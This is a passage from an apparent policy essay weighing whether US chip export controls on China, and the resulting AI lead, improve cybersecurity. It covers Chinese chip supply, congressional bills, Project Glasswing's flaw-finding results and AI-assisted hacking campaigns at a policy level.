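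ChinaTalk looked further ahead and counted only large clusters. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops sets China's compute back by a little over a month at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of rented compute. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay for China's AI models, since Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

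Some data centre operators reacted at once. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that supplies Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land purchase, Mint reports. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian operators looked for American customers. But The Business Times also reports that the price had started to fall in October, so the rule can't explain the whole decline.

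Chinese companies could replace what they lose by renting through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, or in the United States itself, which the rule doesn't cover. Some people in the industry told Mint that small data centres with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. The rule would then turn some legal renting into smuggling, which is harder to observe.

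### Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei should produce about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Financial Times. Alibaba and Baidu together should produce about a million, and Cambricon 300,000. The total supply of up to 3.5 million falls well short of demand for more than 5 million.

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, so these numbers make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide only 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. At 1.6 million chips, the share would be about 3 per cent.

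Two shortages hold Huawei back. Its chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best chipmaking machines and is stuck with a 7-nanometre process that is several years old. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of HBM that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, the Hindustan Times reports. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI.

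The controls on chipmaking equipment are probably the most effective part of the policy, because a chip factory is much harder to smuggle than a server. But some equipment gets through too. In February 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to a restricted Chinese company through South Korea, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

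The November rule may also reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips. About a million of the 3.5 million come from factories outside China. Until November, those factories could approve some Chinese designs themselves, but BIS has since tightened the conditions for doing so. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and others, according to ChinaTalk, though some of those chips are for phones.

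China's chip industry is showing signs of progress. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* cites a 2,850 per cent rise in Chinese chipmakers' profits in the first half of 2026, and a report that a state-backed company is starting to mass-produce the machines that print circuits on chips. Huawei also expects to release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The rise in profits is a poor guide to how much compute China is making, because profits can grow that fast from a very low base or when shortages raise prices.

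In CFR's scenario, Huawei doubles production to 4 million chips in 2027, but its computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's halves to 2 per cent because Nvidia grows faster. That keeps the United States ahead, but the number of chips a hacking group needs does not depend on China's share of the world's chips.

### Bills before Congress

BIS can decide how strictly to apply the November rule and can withdraw it later. Congress could leave it less choice. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews four bills, each aimed at a different weakness:

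- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over renting, so that it would no longer have to regulate the service through the chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, which would make it harder to fool an inspector with dummy servers.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
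- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

Attaching these bills to the defence authorisation act for 2027 would improve their chances, since Congress passes such an act every year. But negotiators could still remove them. In December 2025, they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, from the 2026 act.

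### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese executives have been unusually open about their companies' lack of chips. Martin Lau of Tencent told analysts that the November rule would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, according to the Hindustan Times.

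Smaller developers have fewer reserves. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Lin reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November but is late, and that one source said the new restrictions could push it into 2027.

The rule can't be the whole reason for Zhipu's delay. The model was already late when Reuters reported the problem on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, and data centres have until February to comply. American developers had also made distillation harder that autumn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models soon, and the loss of rented chips to affect mainly the large training runs for new ones.

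These people also have reasons to emphasise the shortage. It gives them an excuse for falling behind and may help them win state support or permission to import H200s. But Lau and Wu run listed companies and would take a risk by misleading investors. High black-market prices and the long search for chips abroad also support what they say. Together, these are good evidence that the controls limit the largest Chinese developers.

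The shortage isn't evidence that hackers lack chips, and it doesn't affect every developer equally. Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres. DeepSeek has its own stock of Nvidia chips and is adapting its software to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The November rule may therefore slow DeepSeek least, although its models are the ones Chinese hackers are known to use most.

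## Whether a lead of some months improves security

A delay in China's models improves security only if someone uses the time. Patel suggested to Huang that American companies could use it to repair their software, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given defenders special models for this purpose.

A lead of some months could improve security if a developer first gives a model that is unusually good at finding flaws to the people who maintain important software. They would use it to find flaws and write patches. This works only if users install the patches before attackers have an equally good model that could find the same flaws.

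Defenders lose their lead when attackers get an equally capable model from any source. Chip controls can delay China's development of such a model, but they don't delay attackers who steal one or jailbreak a public American one. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only nine weeks after its partners got Mythos Preview.

The length of the window also depends on the task. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview on one simulated network after about three months, but still couldn't write a full attack on a browser.

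### What early access achieved

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

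Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were both real and serious.

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports less often. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives totals for flaws of every severity for the same date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the flaws again about three and a half months later.

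| Date | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September 2026 | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Anthropic reported about 270 flaws a month between the two dates. At that rate, it would need more than seven years to report the rest. This estimate is rough, because many of the remaining findings are minor or mistaken and Anthropic has presumably tried to report the worst ones first. Still, when Kimi K3 appeared in July, maintainers had not yet heard about most of what Mythos Preview had found.

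Anthropic attributes the delay to the time people need to check each finding. If that is right, doubling the number of reviewers would help about as much as doubling the window, and the United States could add reviewers without chip controls.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also doubts how dangerous the findings are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Eighteen flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right, Anthropic's partners never had much of a lead. Government tests did show that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out attacks, which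 is a different skill from finding flaws.

OpenAI has its own models for this work, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but much less is publicly known about what defenders have fixed with them.

Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was a public model, so these repairs didn't depend on defenders having a model that attackers lacked.

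A patch protects only those who install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users some time, but an attacker can often find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Many systems are also hard to update. A British government plan put old "legacy" technology at about 28 per cent of the total, according to a note published beside techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, now wants organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

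### The weaknesses attackers are using now

The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly used known flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its judgement that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the agency's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

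Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the weaknesses: default or leaked passwords and keys, badly configured systems, and poorly protected connections between programs. Constantin says, somewhat differently, that Artex typically tries known flaws the victim hasn't patched.

A lead in AI does little to protect against leaked passwords or known software flaws. Scanning a program's code won't change a leaked password, and a known flaw often already has a patch that the system's owner only needs to install. Hackers can exploit both weaknesses with DeepSeek's cheaper models, so keeping China's best model a few months behind wouldn't stop them.

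In the NCSC's annual figures, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing program, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote access service, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. An attack on a public-facing program can exploit a previously unknown flaw, so the figure doesn't show that new flaws are rare.

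There are signs that new flaws will matter more. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that at least two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (Boston 25 News) reports that around the end of October, governments and companies hurried to patch two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language used by 70 per cent of websites. The newest American models have since broken into a hardened network using methods they devised themselves.

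The NCSC can also describe only attacks that somebody noticed, and today's tools are easy to notice. Its assessment is good evidence that a lead would have prevented few of the attacks seen so far, but weaker evidence about what a lead would prevent in 2027, when attackers may have much better models.

Agents can also make old weaknesses more dangerous. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled hackers were once too scarce to spend time on unimportant targets, but agents can search anyone's forgotten websites and old code. "An alert can arrive in seconds," he says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), but defenders can take an hour to decide to switch off an important system. He recommends removing every service, account and connection that an organisation can't justify keeping. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also gives mostly familiar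 advice, such as installing patches, using logins that resist phishing and dividing networks into separate parts.

### Resilience and chip controls

If better security would stop most attacks, governments might do more good by improving it than by delaying Chinese models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For a hospital facing hackers, this would include limiting the ways into its network, being able to isolate an infected machine, and keeping working backups.

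Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond efforts to stop the technology spreading (non-proliferation), such as chip controls. But they favour a "broad portfolio" of defences and accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Their argument therefore puts resilience first without requiring the United States to drop the controls.

Resilience has several advantages over the controls. It works against criminals and Russian spies as well as Chinese spies, and against models that anyone can already download. It doesn't give China a reason to restrict rare earth exports. It also helps with accidents, since a hospital with working backups can restore its records after a fire.

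Resilience takes a long time to build. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". A defender whose agent crashes a machine may have to explain to the board why the factory stopped, while an attacker whose agent does the same may lose only one target.

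*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI has lagged decades behind its invention, partly for good reasons. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If defenders have to be this careful and attackers don't, attackers will often benefit from a new model first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft thinks AI has already given attackers the advantage.

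This makes extra time valuable, but also makes a few months look short. Britain's Cyber Shield, a programme to automate the defence of important networks, will take five years, so a six-month delay in Chinese models would cover a tenth of that time. The Record reports that one function it needs, repairing flaws without human help, doesn't yet exist. The government has committed £60 million to the first phase, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

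A steady lead improves security more than a single delay of the same length, because defenders get a warning each time American models gain a new capability. In December 2026 the NCSC could tell companies what GPT-6.2 Astra had done to a hardened network, probably before any open-weight model could do the same, though the companies still have to act on the warning.

Chip controls complement better security, but they would do little for defenders who didn't use the extra time to improve their systems. Better security would be worth having even without the controls. The two policies hardly compete for money, since chip companies and their customers bear most of the controls' costs. They may compete more for politicians' attention, because announcing a new chip rule is much easier than persuading thousands of companies to replace old machines.

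### How the American lead looks from Beijing

While American defenders have a better model, American hackers could have one too. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, raised this danger in September 2026 in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He didn't say that anyone had used either model against China.

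Chen's ministry itself conducts espionage, though China denies hacking other countries, and he did not mention China's own operations. He also used the article to criticise foreign export controls and closed models, so he had reasons to stress the danger. But his description of the models' abilities broadly agrees with the British government's tests.

The extra time to fix software also mainly helps the American side. Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese companies, so a Chinese power company can't use Mythos Preview to check its own software, though it does benefit when Anthropic's partners patch a program it also uses. An American lead gives Chinese defenders no extra time to fix software made and used only in China, and it may give American attackers more time to exploit that software.

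Chinese officials therefore have a defensive reason to want an equally capable model as soon as possible. China wanted to lead in AI before 2022 and would probably want such a model anyway, so this doesn't mean that the controls caused the race. But Chen's article makes it harder to assume that Beijing will see an American lead as protective.

### Deterrence, attribution and escalation

An American lead could deter Chinese hackers in two ways. They might expect their attacks to fail because defenders have used better models to repair their systems, or they might fear retaliation.

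Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that Chinese models make this harder because their developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report crimes committed with their products. He cites an attack on Taiwan in July 2026, in which up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The company that discovered the attack couldn't tell which model had run the agents.

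Punishment was slow even before hackers had AI agents. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains from a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group had operated since 2018 and targeted NASA and the Senate. It worked for a company whose clients included Chen's ministry and the PLA. The FBI had domains to seize because the group's scanning machines all reported to them, but a hacker who runs a downloaded model privately doesn't need a central domain to use the model.

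Lee's point about developers is sound, but investigators have other evidence. CrowdStrike linked the Vapor Panda campaign to a Chinese espionage group without help from DeepSeek, partly because it recovered the group's instructions. Lee's argument also suggests an unusual benefit of keeping Chinese models far behind, which is that more hackers would have to use Claude or ChatGPT, where the developers might see them. Relay services would still hide some of the hackers' names.

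The lead doesn't seem to have deterred espionage. Vapor Panda's campaign took place when American models were clearly ahead. Lee writes that Taiwan counted 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024, and that people he met there mentioned such numbers without much alarm. He sees a gap between the scale of the spying and the weakness of the response, and thinks this is where AI enters the contest between Washington and Beijing. A better American model doesn't close that gap unless the government is willing to respond more strongly.

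Sabotage may be different, because a country that switches off another's power grid risks war. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many experts think Chinese groups are already gaining access to foreign infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a conflict. The groups haven't used this access for a major attack on the United States, but that could be because they fear retaliation or because there has been no war.

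A lead could also make a crisis more dangerous. If Chinese commanders expected American defenders to find and remove their access soon, they would have a reason to use it first. Spying and preparation for sabotage also look much the same at first, and an AI agent can go from entry to stealing data within minutes. Officials might then have to decide how to respond before they knew the intruder's purpose or even which country was responsible. No public case shows this happening. The danger is probably small in ordinary times, because using the access would harm China much more than losing it. That could change during a confrontation over Taiwan.

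### What three, six or twelve months would buy

The value of a lead depends on how much better the leading model is and what defenders can finish before the lead ends. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* cites a letter in which British ministers put the doubling time at about four months. The second column of the table uses both rates.

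| Lead | Length of tasks the leading model can do, compared with the trailing one | What defenders could finish | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 to 1.7 times | Repairs to a company's own code, with automatic updates | Defenders get the model at once and have staff ready |
| 6 months | 2.4 to 2.8 times | Many open-source repairs, including installation | Reviewers can check findings nearly as fast as the model makes them |
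| 12 months | 6 to 8 times | Replacement of some old systems and changes to how staff log in | Governments and companies pay for the work, and no equal model reaches hackers another way |

A three-month lead is barely enough time to find flaws in open-source software, fix them and get the patches installed. If a patch takes two weeks and users have another 45 days to install it, about a month remains for finding, checking and reporting the flaw. If the maintainer needs the full 90 days, users have no time to install the patch. With a six-month lead, they would still have three months.

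The controls deserve credit only for the months they add to the lead. In mid-2026, open-weight models lagged at hacking by four to seven months. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run alone might account for about three of those months. The chip shortage and all other causes would account for the remaining one to four. The November rule on renting chips might add as many as three more months.

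Three extra months would help most if they lengthened the defenders' window from about three months to six, and if Anthropic and others had enough reviewers to use the time. They would help much less if hackers could already get an equally capable model by stealing or jailbreaking one, or if they kept getting in with leaked passwords. A twelve-month lead would help even slow organisations such as hospitals, but the controls are unlikely to produce one by themselves.
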